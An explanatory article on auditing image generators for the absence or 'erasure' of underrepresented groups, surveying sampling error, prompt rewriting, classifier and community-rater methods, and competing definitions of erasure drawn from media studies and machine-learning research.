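# Erasure of underrepresented groups in image generators: what it means when a model shows no one from a population

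## What does it mean for an image generator to show no one from a group?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, turns a written prompt into a new picture. Someone who asks for "a person" gets a face with an apparent age, sex and skin colour, although the prompt mentioned none of these. Some kinds of people appear in these pictures very often, and others seldom or never. Researchers who notice such a gap often write that the model "erases" the missing group.

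For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed fourteen users of the image generator Stable Diffusion and showed them sets of fifty images, each set generated from a single prompt. One participant was a woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh. She found no women among the fifty faces for "a person from Bangladesh." The fifty for "a woman from Bangladesh" seemed to her fairly accurate as pictures of women. But she said of her own people, "We're small but we're there," and none of the faces looked like anyone from her community.

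She reported that a sample contained no recognisable member of a group. A sample is the finite set of images that someone generates and looks through, so her report covers only a hundred pictures seen by one viewer. Drawing a conclusion about Stable Diffusion from it requires some knowledge of where the pictures come from.

### Every picture is a random draw

Most of the generators that researchers have audited are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt at each step, until a picture remains. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which different seeds produced easily distinguishable images and certain seeds repeatedly produced the same visual patterns.

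The starting noise also helps determine who appears. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for noise that makes the prompt "photo of a doctor" produce a doctor of a chosen race and gender. The search often failed when the researchers ran it directly on that prompt, so they split it into two stages. When it succeeds, it shows that the model can produce, say, a Black woman doctor without any mention of race or gender. But such an image might still almost never appear in ordinary use, where the noise is random.

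For any prompt, a generator has a distribution of possible pictures, some far more likely than others. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic defaults" for the part of that distribution that covers details the prompt leaves out. In its main example, colour, a generator and a faster replacement for it can both produce plausible cars but favour different colours, which no single picture would reveal. Models can likewise favour different groups of people without any single picture showing it. A model's true rate for a group is the share that the group would have in an endless run of images from the same prompt.

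An audit can generate only a limited number of images, so a group may be missing by chance. If the true rate is two in a hundred, sets of fifty will average one such face, but some sets will have three and others none. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, two identical distributions appeared to differ by about 0.2 on average when 64 images were drawn from each, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. Fixing the seeds in advance makes a run repeatable but does not reduce this error, because the repeated run is still one sample. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, used fixed seeds for the models that anyone can download.

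### The model and the product around it

Few people use an image model directly. Most use ChatGPT or a similar product, in which other software also affects the picture. In many of these products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Image generation* gives an example in which a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf becomes a longer text. The new text adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "heartwarming". When the request is for a person, the added words may determine what sort of person appears.

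OpenAI lets developers read the rewritten prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary users mostly cannot see it, and that the rewriting can add stereotypes of its own. According to Microsoft's *prompt transformation* documentation, customers cannot turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older model, and the same prompt may be rewritten differently each time. The images therefore vary with both the random choice of wording and the random noise used to generate them.

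Filters can also reduce the number of images in a sample. A second, longer OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, states that all prompts and all generated images are filtered, so a block can come before or after the image is made. When Ghosh and colleagues generated fifty images of "a woman from Venezuela", eight came back as black squares because a safety filter had marked them as too sexual to display, which left 42 for the Venezuelan woman they interviewed to look at. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) got no image for 21.2% of their requests to Google's Nano Banana 2, and most of those requests were about race, religion or profession.

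Urman and colleagues conclude that researchers should audit the system as deployed. That is plainly right for claims about what users see. Claims about the image model alone require images made without a prompt rewriter or filter, which outsiders cannot get from most commercial products. A count of faces in ChatGPT's images can therefore support the claim that ChatGPT showed nobody from a group, but not the claim that the model inside it cannot draw that group.

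### Missing when the prompt leaves the group open

An explicit prompt names a group, and an open prompt, such as "a person", does not. Many prompts are explicit about some traits and open about others. For example, "a woman from Bangladesh" specifies sex and country but not whether the woman is Indigenous. So the prompt was open with respect to the community of the woman in the interviews, and that community was absent from the images. Similarly, a Canadian man of Asian descent identified with none of the images generated for "a person from Canada" or "a man from Canada".

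The evidence for this kind of absence is a count over many images generated from a prompt that does not mention the group. Such counts come from audits, which are studies that generate images from set prompts and measure who appears in them. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of "a person" and kept 1,000 faces from each. They then used a classifier, a model that assigns labels to images, to sort the faces by gender, race and age. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

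Other audits compare the generated images with census figures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses prompts that hint at a race without naming it, such as "person with the last name Chen", with 100 images for each. In the images from Google's Imagen-4 Fast, the share of faces that a classifier labelled Black was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%.

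Not every audit counts how often a group appears. Before the interviews, two of the same researchers had tested the plain prompt "person" in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023). They scored how closely the results resembled images of particular groups, checked the scores by eye, and found that a "person" in Stable Diffusion looks most like a light-skinned Western man. They too wrote that Indigenous identities were being erased. Similarity scores can show which group the default output most resembles, but they don't give a rate for any group.

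Even a simple count depends on what the researcher decides to count. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had ChatGPT illustrate twenty short scenes about a judge, none of which mentioned anyone's sex or race. All twenty judges were white men, but twelve of the pictures had women in the background. The set therefore shows no women only if the researcher counts just the judges.

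Ferreira also raises the deeper difficulty that a prompt like "a technology conference" has no correct mix of people until someone says whether the conference is in Silicon Valley or Nairobi. An auditor who wants to call a group's share too low therefore has to pick a comparison population, the distribution of groups against which to judge the images.

### Missing even on request

In the summer of 2025 Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia, gave ChatGPT a photograph of herself and asked for a better headshot, specifying that her left arm ends below the elbow. The BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me* reports that her repeated attempts produced images of a woman with two arms or with a metal prosthetic device. ChatGPT's explanation was that it lacked the data, but a chatbot's account of its own failures is weak evidence about their cause. In early October, after the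 BBC had asked about the case, she tried again and it worked. OpenAI said it had recently improved the model.

Smith's explicit, precise prompt did not help her, although someone whom the model leaves out by default can often get a picture by asking. Her case differs from those of the Bangladeshi woman and the Canadian man, who never saw what a prompt naming their own community would produce. What was true of ChatGPT when she tried it in August was also no longer true in October.

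To show this more generally, a researcher needs explicit prompts, repeated draws and a comparison, because a model may be bad at drawing a scene whoever is in it. Dai and colleagues wrote each prompt in three versions. One describes a scene and leaves an attribute open, one adds the stereotypical attribute, and one adds its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". It also drew a man in every image sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In the scenes where the default was strongest, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. Both kinds of request used the same scenes, so the difficulty of drawing the scene can't explain the difference. In 31% of the images for the counter-stereotypical request, the stereotype appeared instead of the requested attribute.

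These percentages describe a set of hard cases. The researchers kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so 54% is not the success rate of explicit prompts in general. The automated judges also had trouble detecting some attributes, and for disability and sexual orientation they mostly labelled images "neither". For groups like these, a failed request may mean that the model did not draw the attribute or that the judge missed it.

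### Present, but not as members know themselves

Sometimes a model shows a group when asked, but members of the group say they can't find themselves in the images. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people looked at generated images of disability. The models repeatedly produced reductive archetypes, including the wheelchair in the title. An auditor who only counted wheelchairs would conclude that the models had succeeded in representing disabled people.

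Three nonbinary people interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues made this kind of complaint. One said the images for "a person of nonbinary gender" looked like "women-lite". The researchers checked this by scoring the images' similarity to those for "woman" and "man". The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for women and from 0.38 to 0.46 for men, so the participant's description was accurate. Evidence about whether images of nonbinary people should look different has to come from members of the group, because similarity scores can't measure that.

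*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) shows one way to collect it. The study involved one organisation for people with vision impairments in Kenya and two for people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had first collected about 400 real photographs that show its community as it wishes to appear, with a written description of each. The researchers used a hundred descriptions per community to generate images with three generators, and a representative of the organisation rated the results from 1 to 5. A correctly drawn braille display matters to the Kenyan blind community, but so does seeing blind students in school and at work, because many people around them think that educating a blind child is pointless. A checklist of visible objects would include the braille display but not the reason these scenes matter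 to the community.

Ratings like these have weaknesses. One person represents each community, though after long consultation, and the raters could not consistently tell a bad portrayal from a badly made image. Community members also disagree with each other. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people assessed generated images of their own cultures. Participants warned against relying on metrics that don't capture how a community feels, but they did not all agree on what harm the images would do.

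### From a missing face to a charge of erasure

When no one from a group appears among fifty generated faces, the objection is to what Ghosh and colleagues and many others call representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or ignored. This differs from allocational harm, such as losing a loan because a bank's software turns down applicants from one group. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, count omission among representational harms and tie it to social status, meaning whether people can take part in society as equals. Counting faces can't establish this claim, because it is about how pictures affect people.

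Someone who says that a group is missing from a model's images may mean one of three things. *Absence* means that a sample contains no recognisable member of the group. *Under-representation* means that the model's true rate for the group is below a stated comparison rate, so showing it requires estimating the true rate and choosing a comparison. *Erasure* is a charge of representational harm, that a system leaves a group out or makes it indistinct. These do not always occur together. Wei and colleagues write of "near-erasure" and call young Black women "largely absent", but at 1.3%, or thirteen faces in a thousand, the group is not absent, though it is under-represented by the comparison they chose.

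Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed an Indian man from a city, who found that nearly all the pictures of his country were rural. He thought this made sense because most Indians live in the countryside, and he would have accepted one or two urban images out of fifty, but he got none. Whether fifty pictures are enough to show that the model falls below even this low rate depends on how easily a sample that small misses a small group.

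Ghosh and colleagues use "erasure" to mean a lack of representation, so they would count his case as erasure. Engelmann and Susser use the word only when a group appears but is shown wearing the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. They treat never appearing at all as a separate failure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) documents other definitions used in research on language systems.

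## When does a missing group count as erased?

Researchers treated a group's absence from television as a harm decades before image generators existed. George Gerbner and a team of analysts classified the 762 leading characters in samples of American network drama from 1967 to 1969. Three-quarters or more were male, and similar majorities were American, unmarried and middle or upper class. Gerbner wrote in *Violence in Television Drama* (Gerbner, 1972): "Representation in the fictional world signifies social existence; absence means symbolic annihilation." The encyclopedia entry *Symbolic annihilation* credits the sentence to a 1976 article by Gerbner and Larry Gross, but it first appeared no later than the 1972 study.

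Gerbner's reasoning depended on casting. He argued that writers create every character for a purpose, and that they typically gave a woman a leading part when the story needed romance or a family. People who watch such stories every day learn from the cast who matters and who doesn't.

The part of the argument about purpose doesn't apply to image generators, because nobody decided that all fifty faces for "a person from Bangladesh" should be men. The part about viewers might apply, but it belongs to cultivation theory, Gerbner's account of how television affects its audience. According to the film journal Filmicon (2021), scholars have criticised both the theory's methods and its concepts.

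*The Symbolic Annihilation of Women* (Tuchman, 1978) applied the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to women in television, newspapers, magazines and advertising. Tuchman argued that the media could annihilate women by largely ignoring them, but also by showing them as victims or consumers. Gill's *Gender* lists the three parts of the idea as "absence," "trivialization," and "condemnation." A count of women on screen would detect only absence.

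Kitch (1997) says that most histories of women in the media from that period relied on what Tuchman called "the reflection hypothesis", the assumption that media images mirror real life. Gerbner, however, had written that the society on screen is "not a mirror". A census is the obvious comparison if pictures mirror a society, but if they don't, a group's absence may indicate something about its standing regardless of the census figure. Researchers who define erasure for AI systems still disagree about this.

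### Definitions from machine learning

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) took the idea directly from Tuchman. They divided erasure into omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where only a one-dimensional version of it appears. To look for simplification, they had a model write 2,500 descriptions of fifty cities. Eight of the ten cities described most in terms of culture were Western, and seven of the ten described most in terms of the economy were African or Asian.

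One study looked for omission by asking travel applications built on a language model which city to visit, and collected 280 answers. Eight of 22 world regions never came up, among them Western Africa and Micronesia. Both count as omitted, but if the recommendations had been in proportion to population, Western Africa would have come up at least a dozen times, while Micronesia, with well under a million people, almost certainly would not have come up at all.

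Most other definitions come from attempts to list the harms AI systems can do. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) sorted 43 existing measures of bias in natural language processing (NLP) systems by the harms each captures. Under their definition, a system erases a social group when its members lack "adequate representation", whether or not anyone intended this.

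Whether a missing group counts as erased then depends on what "adequate" means, and Dev and colleagues give no threshold. In their example, the United States may have fewer female than male surgeons, but female surgeons exist, and they want systems to represent such diversity "independent of statistical presence". So matching the real proportions is not enough for them. They also assume that a group's vulnerability to harm depends on whether it is dominant, a simplification they find useful for measurement.

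Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, wrote about software that labels pictures rather than generates them. They say an image tagger erases a group when it fails to apply the right tags to the group's members, or to objects and activities tied to their identity. In their examples, one tagger does not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs, and another labels a march of women suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out why the women were marching. They argue that such failures are harmful because they help reproduce social hierarchies.

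This definition is hard to apply to open prompts. A tagger that leaves "person" off a photograph of a woman in a hijab has mislabeled a real person, but the prompt "a person" doesn't refer to anyone in particular whom a generator could misrepresent. The definition fits explicit prompts better. Katzman and colleagues also count it as erasure if a tagger cannot label a menorah because its vocabulary has no such tag, and ChatGPT's failure to draw Jess Smith's left arm as she described it looks like the same kind of failure.

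*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does from the harm that follows. It draws on the theory that people do things by speaking. For example, asking "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and one effect may be that someone passes the salt. An erasing act disempowers a group by making a harmful social hierarchy seem simpler, or the groups within it more alike, than they are. Saying that bisexuality isn't real is such an act because it removes one group from the range of sexualities. The harm is the act's effect, which is to entrench the hierarchy.

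Generating a portrait of a white woman doesn't amount to asserting that Australia has no Indigenous people, and it is unclear whether generating a hundred such portraits does. Corvi and colleagues restrict their framework to language and consider whether an erasing act occurs, not how often. They believe the framework could be extended to other media and to frequency, but only with some adaptation.

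Engelmann and Susser use "omission" for a group's complete absence from generated images. They use "erasure" for images that show a group with another group's symbols, a problem that counting how often the group appears would miss. They argue that a group shown this way gradually loses what made it distinct, and with it the power to define itself. The images of nonbinary people that one interviewee called "women-lite" fit this description better than the absence of Bangladesh's Indigenous women from generated images does.

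Their own example of erasure, the lack of image labels for nonbinary people, blurs the distinction because a missing label looks like omission. That omission causes erasure when software must label every face, because the software will label a nonbinary person "man" or "woman". A generator given an open prompt doesn't have to label anyone, so it can leave nonbinary people out of a thousand portraits without presenting any of them as something else.

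### A definition with six parts

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* offers something closer to a form that each researcher has to fill in. On its definition, erasure is a de-emphasis of some target. The de-emphasis occurs in an object of analysis that is supposed to reflect certain base knowledge, and it becomes apparent by comparison with an alternative that would do less to reproduce a set of background conditions. The six components are:

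- Target: who or what the system may have erased. This can be a group or an individual, but also a language, a topic or a history.
- Object of analysis: where the researcher looks for the erasure, such as one output or a thousand.
- Background conditions: the social or historical patterns that the researcher judges it wrong to reproduce.
- Base knowledge: the information that the object of analysis ought to reflect.
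- Alternative: a better output, which reflects the same base knowledge but does less to continue the pattern. The system need not be able to produce it.
- De-emphasis: how the actual output makes the target less prominent than the alternative would.

The paper's main example is an automatic news summary saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The summary is the object of analysis, the role of the police is the target, and the original article is the base knowledge. The vague wording de-emphasizes that role, and a better alternative would be "police officers shot and killed him". The background condition is the news media's habit of playing down police violence. Without that habit, the sentence would be badly written but would not count as erasure.

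The definition was designed for text, and several of its components apply differently to pictures. A summary can't fairly be faulted for omitting something its source article never mentioned. The prompt "a person from Australia" has no source article, so an auditor has to decide what the pictures should reflect, which could be the country's population, the photographs of Australians online, or something else.

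One sentence can mention a dozen groups, but a portrait shows one person and so leaves out nearly everyone. Most existing work looks for erasure in patterns across many outputs, so *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* encourages researchers to consider cases where a single output is enough to establish it. When a prompt asks for one person without naming a group, an auditor has little choice but to look at many images. A single image might be enough if the prompt names the group or the image shows a crowd.

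De-emphasis also works differently in images than in text. A writer can mention "a person" and say nothing about race, but a photorealistic portrait has to show some skin colour and features. If a group is missing from a set of portraits, people from other groups have taken its place. Pictures can also play down people who are present by making them small or blurred or putting them at the back. An auditor could argue that this happened to the women in the background of Ferreira's pictures of judges.

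Suppose an auditor generates a hundred images of "a person from Australia" and finds no Indigenous faces. The object of analysis is those hundred images, from one model on one date. The target is Indigenous Australians, but the auditor still has to say whether that means Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples together or separately, and how anyone could recognise them in a portrait.

For background conditions, the auditor can point to Australia's long record of official exclusion. Until 1967, the constitution left Aboriginal people out of official population counts. The base knowledge might be that Indigenous people are about 4% of the country's population today.

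The alternative is harder to choose. Four Indigenous faces in a hundred would match the population. But at that rate, someone who generated four pictures would see no Indigenous face about 85% of the time, so an auditor who cares about what ordinary users see might want more. How the four people are shown also matters. If they all wore ceremonial body paint, the number would be right, but the pictures would suggest that Indigenous people never look like ordinary Australians. An auditor who had listed that pattern among the background conditions would have to reject this alternative. The de-emphasis is the difference between the alternative the auditor chooses and the hundred images, which show only other Australians.

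A count of zero in a hundred images provides only the object of analysis and a name for the target. It doesn't specify the background conditions, the base knowledge or the alternative, and de-emphasis can't be measured without an alternative. Adding a census figure sets both what the images should reflect and what a better set would look like, usually without an argument for either.

Published research has the same gap. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* reviews nine papers on erasure in language systems and finds that researchers rarely describe what a better system would do instead, so the reviewers often had to guess it from the measurements. One of the nine, by Schwöbel and colleagues, measures how likely a model is to complete "I am from" with a country's name, then compares that probability to the country's share of the world's English speakers. The reviewers object that the paper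 gives no clear reason for using English speakers as the baseline instead of, say, the model's users.

### Three hard cases

The definitions agree fairly well about Indigenous Australians, a small group with a history of exclusion, but they disagree about groups that lack one of those features. The conclusions below are inferences from the wording of each definition, since none of these works applies its definition to these cases.

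| Definition | Absent group with no history of exclusion | Small group absent from a sample, at a rate that matches its population share | Absent dominant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | Erasure by omission, if the group counts as a culture | Erasure by omission | Erasure by omission |
| Dev and colleagues | Probably not erasure | Can be erasure | Not erasure |
| Katzman and colleagues | Not erasure | Can be erasure, if it reproduces a hierarchy | Not erasure |
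| Corvi and colleagues | Not erasure | Unclear without an erasing act | Not erasure, unless it disempowers another group |
| Engelmann and Susser | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* | Not erasure, unless the auditor can name a pattern that it continues | Depends on the alternative | Usually not, but it can be |

People with green eyes are a reasonable example of a group with no history of exclusion. If a thousand portraits contained none, this would not count as erasure under most of the definitions, because no harmful hierarchy ranks people by eye colour. It might count under the six-part definition, whose background conditions can include a system's own past behaviour. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* gives the example of an employee whose contributions regularly go missing from automatic meeting summaries, a pattern that need not involve any social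 group. If one generator after another left out green-eyed people, an auditor could cite that record, but would still have to explain why the omission was bad.

Two of the people whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether population share should guide who appears in generated images. A man from an Indian city accepted it as a guide. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh felt that her people should appear however few they are, which is close to what Dev and colleagues say about female surgeons. In her view, matching population share doesn't justify almost never showing her community.

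Corvi and colleagues partly support her. Their list of erasing acts includes dismissing a group's needs because it has few members. But that describes what a person might say in defence of the images, not the images themselves. Engelmann and Susser add that even an accurate picture can help keep a group in a lower position. An auditor can't reach a verdict under the six-part definition without first choosing an alternative set of images for comparison. A generator that matches the census has de-emphasised nobody compared with a proportional set, but it may have erased several communities compared with a set in which every community appears at least once.

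A dominant group's absence can matter when it hides that group's responsibility for harming others. Dev and colleagues assume that dominant groups are not the vulnerable ones, and Katzman and colleagues tie the harm of erasure to groups that a hierarchy already places lower down. In the news summary, however, the police disappear from the sentence and the harm falls on other people. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* cites similar research on accounts of colonial history that never mention the colonising states, where the harm falls on Indigenous communities. A generated picture of a colonial massacre that showed only the victims would be a visual equivalent. An absence of white faces from portraits of "a person", by contrast, would not hide anyone's responsibility.

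### A rate or a judgement

Some of these definitions, such as Qadri and colleagues' omission and Schwöbel and colleagues' comparison with population figures, let an auditor measure erasure. Two people who apply the same rule to the same outputs should get nearly the same answer, and they can repeat the exercise when a new model comes out. But an auditor cannot use the number to distinguish an absence that continues an old injustice from one that doesn't matter, as with Western Africa and Micronesia.

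The number also doesn't show which harm occurred. Katzman and colleagues sort the ways of measuring unfairness in image taggers into five kinds and find that each can measure erasure, stereotyping or either of two other harms, so a skewed distribution of tags might be evidence of any of the four. They recommend that researchers say which harm they mean and use several kinds of measurement.

Under the other definitions, erasure is a judgement that a count can support. An auditor and a developer could agree about every face in the Australian sample and still disagree about whether the model erased anyone, because they disagree about what the images ought to reflect. The six-part definition doesn't resolve this disagreement. It lets auditors choose their own background conditions, so a determined auditor could probably find a pattern that makes almost any gap count as erasure. But the auditor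 has to state the choice, so the developer can dispute it directly instead of arguing about the word "erasure".

Once both have accepted the choices, what remains is mostly counting. Engelmann and Susser would object that no metric can settle a question about equal standing, because they think people have to debate it in public. The definition also affects how a developer can answer a charge of erasure. Raising the share of Indigenous faces to 4% is enough if erasure is a rate, but if it is a judgement, the developer also has to show that four people in body paint are an acceptable picture of Indigenous Australians.

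## What makes a generated face recognisable as a member of a group?

Researchers can, at least in principle, ask the person in a photograph about their ethnicity, but a generated portrait shows no real person to ask. In *Stable Bias*, an early audit of three image generators, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out that the people in generated images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers interpret as social markers. Auditors therefore record a *perceived group*, the group that a viewer or a piece of software assigns to a face.

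If an auditor reports no Indigenous faces among a hundred portraits of Australians, it means that whoever labelled the faces judged none of them to be Indigenous. Someone else might have labelled them differently.

### Classifiers, raters and members

Large audits mostly rely on classifiers because paying people to look through tens of thousands of images would cost too much. Wei and colleagues used FairFace, a common face classifier, on 56,000 faces. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher and colleagues sent each image to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and told it to choose exactly one "apparent" race or ethnicity from White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other.

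Human raters can replace or check the classifier, and whether they belong to the group in question can matter a great deal. A rater from another continent would probably have missed the absence that the Indigenous woman from Bangladesh noticed. Even growing up in the same country may not be enough. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, noticed that generated people from Northeast India kept appearing in red clothes. All four researchers grew up in India, but they could only guess that red might be common in the region's traditional dress.

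Which of these judges an auditor needs depends on the harm. Gerbner worried about what television audiences learn from the cast, and for that harm, ordinary viewers' impressions matter. If the complaint is that people can't find themselves in the pictures, only those people can judge whether they do. A classifier's label can be a useful substitute for either kind of judgment, but someone has to check that it matches the judgment it replaces.

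### Groups without a label

A classifier can output only the labels its makers gave it, so an audit that relies on one can find a group missing only if that group has a label. FairFace has seven race labels, but Wei and colleagues found that it did much worse on photographs of real Latino and Indian people than on those of other groups. They therefore reported only four groups: White, Black, Asian and "Others", which combines Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

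The "Others" category covers a lot of people, since India alone has more inhabitants than Europe and Northern America together. If a model drew plenty of Latino faces but no Indian ones, the figure for "Others" could still look adequate, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. FairFace has no label for Indigenous peoples, so a portrait that most Australians would recognise as Aboriginal would still get one of the seven labels and be counted as a member of another group.

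Mucher and colleagues put Native American and Pacific Islander faces into "other", on the grounds that classifiers without special training are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces. The reason is sensible, but the groups that software recognises worst are then missing from the audit, so nobody can tell from it whether generators leave them out.

A longer list of groups helps reveal that a group is missing only if the audit counts faces by those groups. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an audit from TikTok, started from the five groups in the US government's 1997 standard (White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander). It added South Asian and generated 2,000 training faces for each of the six groups, but used the groups only to train a classifier of skin tone. The audit itself counts two genders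 and five bands of skin tone. A Native American face is therefore counted as a face with, say, tan or brown skin, and the longer list makes the absence of such faces no easier to detect.

Another problem is that the training faces came from RealisticVision v5.1, one of the nine generators that Jin and colleagues later audited. The software therefore learned the facial features of "a native American" from a model whose pictures of people were under investigation.

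### How well people and classifiers agree

Merging groups is easier to defend if viewers can't tell them apart. To test whether they can, Wei and colleagues recruited 19 people by word of mouth and showed each of them 300 generated faces, fifty for each of six groups. The raters gave their first impression of each face, taking about three seconds on average. An answer counted as correct if it matched the race named in the face's prompt.

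By this standard, the raters correctly identified 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. They did much worse with the rest, calling Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the limits lie in judging these groups by sight, whether a person or a classifier does the judging. The study doesn't quite show that, because the "correct" answer was only a word in a prompt. If a generator draws much the same face for "Indian" and "Latino", even careful raters will fail to tell them apart, and the researchers noticed that some of the models did this. FairFace's difficulty with real photographs suggests that the generators aren't the whole explanation. A second test found that the three merged groups also overlap in FairFace's internal representation of faces,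 but this is weak support because it relies on the same classifier whose errors it is meant to explain. The results also pool all 19 raters, so they don't show whether Indian or Middle Eastern viewers would have done better.

The high scores also call for caution, because every face came from a prompt that named a race, and a model may exaggerate the features it associates with that word. Faces generated from the prompt "a person" could well be more ambiguous.

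Mucher and colleagues checked their classifier on images from the audit itself. Two members of the team labelled 300 images chosen at random, and the researchers compared their answers with each other and with Gemini's. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Suppose that two raters each call 80% of faces White and 20% Black without even looking. They will still agree on 68% of the faces, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa takes the agreement beyond this chance level and divides it by the most that was possible:

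kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 90% of faces, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The two humans had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini, so the classifier agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. For the Hispanic category alone, a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.463. The competing label was White in 59% of the disagreements over that category and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the humans labelled them White, but the humans also disagreed with each other. Such disagreement is unsurprising because, as Mucher and colleagues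 note, Hispanic people can have any physical appearance.

Two colleagues on the same project probably share more assumptions than two strangers would, so the kappa of 0.786 may overstate how well two strangers would agree. A random sample of 300 also contains very few faces from any group that generators rarely depict, so the overall kappa can be high while providing almost no evidence about the groups that may be absent.

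### Groups with no visible sign

Viewers can see some cues to race in a face, even if they disagree about them, but a face doesn't show religion, sexual orientation, deafness or epilepsy. A portrait cropped at the shoulders would not show Jess Smith's left arm. Indigenous identity is often just as hard to see. The usual official test in Australia is descent, self-identification and acceptance by the community, and an auditor can't judge any of these from a portrait.

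Some people in a real crowd are gay whether or not anyone can tell, but people in a generated image have no sexual orientation beyond what the image shows. An auditor therefore can't count how many of a thousand generated people are gay. Counting how many a viewer would take for gay mostly measures the viewer's stereotypes. Even a perfectly fair generator would produce no recognisably gay people in a thousand plain portraits, so finding none isn't evidence of erasure.

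A different prompt can make members of some of these groups recognisable. "A married couple on holiday" allows a generator to show two men, "a family celebrating a religious festival" requires it to depict a particular festival, and a full-length picture can show a missing limb or a white cane. It is much harder to think of a scene that would show that an accountant is Indigenous.

### Recognised by the headdress

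Generators can make people from underrepresented groups recognisable by putting them in costume. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking and buying groceries, with 25 images per prompt. They scored how closely these images resembled the model's pictures of a person from the same country when the prompt mentioned no activity, so a high score means the activity made little difference. The average was 0.36 for the United States, where people wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. It was 0.88 for Papua New Guinea, where people appeared shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing.

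Adding the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians had a similar effect. When the researchers asked for people wearing caps, the Americans wore caps, but the Indigenous Americans still wore feathered headgear. Americans in Parliament sat in chairs in an official chamber, while Indigenous Americans in Parliament gathered around a fire. Religion had the same effect in images of India, where a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap but a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skull-cap. The researchers call this *exoticism*, which means that a model exaggerates some feature of a culture and keeps it even when the prompt calls for something else. They describe these images but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how often the headgear appeared when the prompt asked for a cap.

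An audit that counts only recognisable members of a group in effect rewards stereotypes. A rater who sees a feathered headdress will record an Indigenous person, so a model that draws the costume gets credit for including the group. If the developer corrects the stereotype and the model draws the same person in a baseball cap, a rater may record them as White, Latino or Asian. The count of Indigenous people then falls to zero, even though the picture has improved.

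An open prompt such as "a person" gives an auditor no good way to tell whether a generated face belongs to a group, because only appearance connects the two. An explicit prompt supplies the connection by naming the group. An auditor can ask for an Indigenous American in a cap, check for the cap, and then ask Indigenous Americans whether the image looks like somebody they might know. For groups that strangers recognise mainly by costume, this test gives better evidence than any count of faces generated from an open prompt.

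### Sorting pictures without naming a race

Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid assigning a race or gender to any face. They began with 68 prompts that combined terms for ethnicity, such as "Latinx" or "Pacific Islander", with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". Three generators, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, produced 2,040 images from these prompts. A vision model then converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for images that look alike. A clustering algorithm sorted the images into 24 groups by their embeddings.

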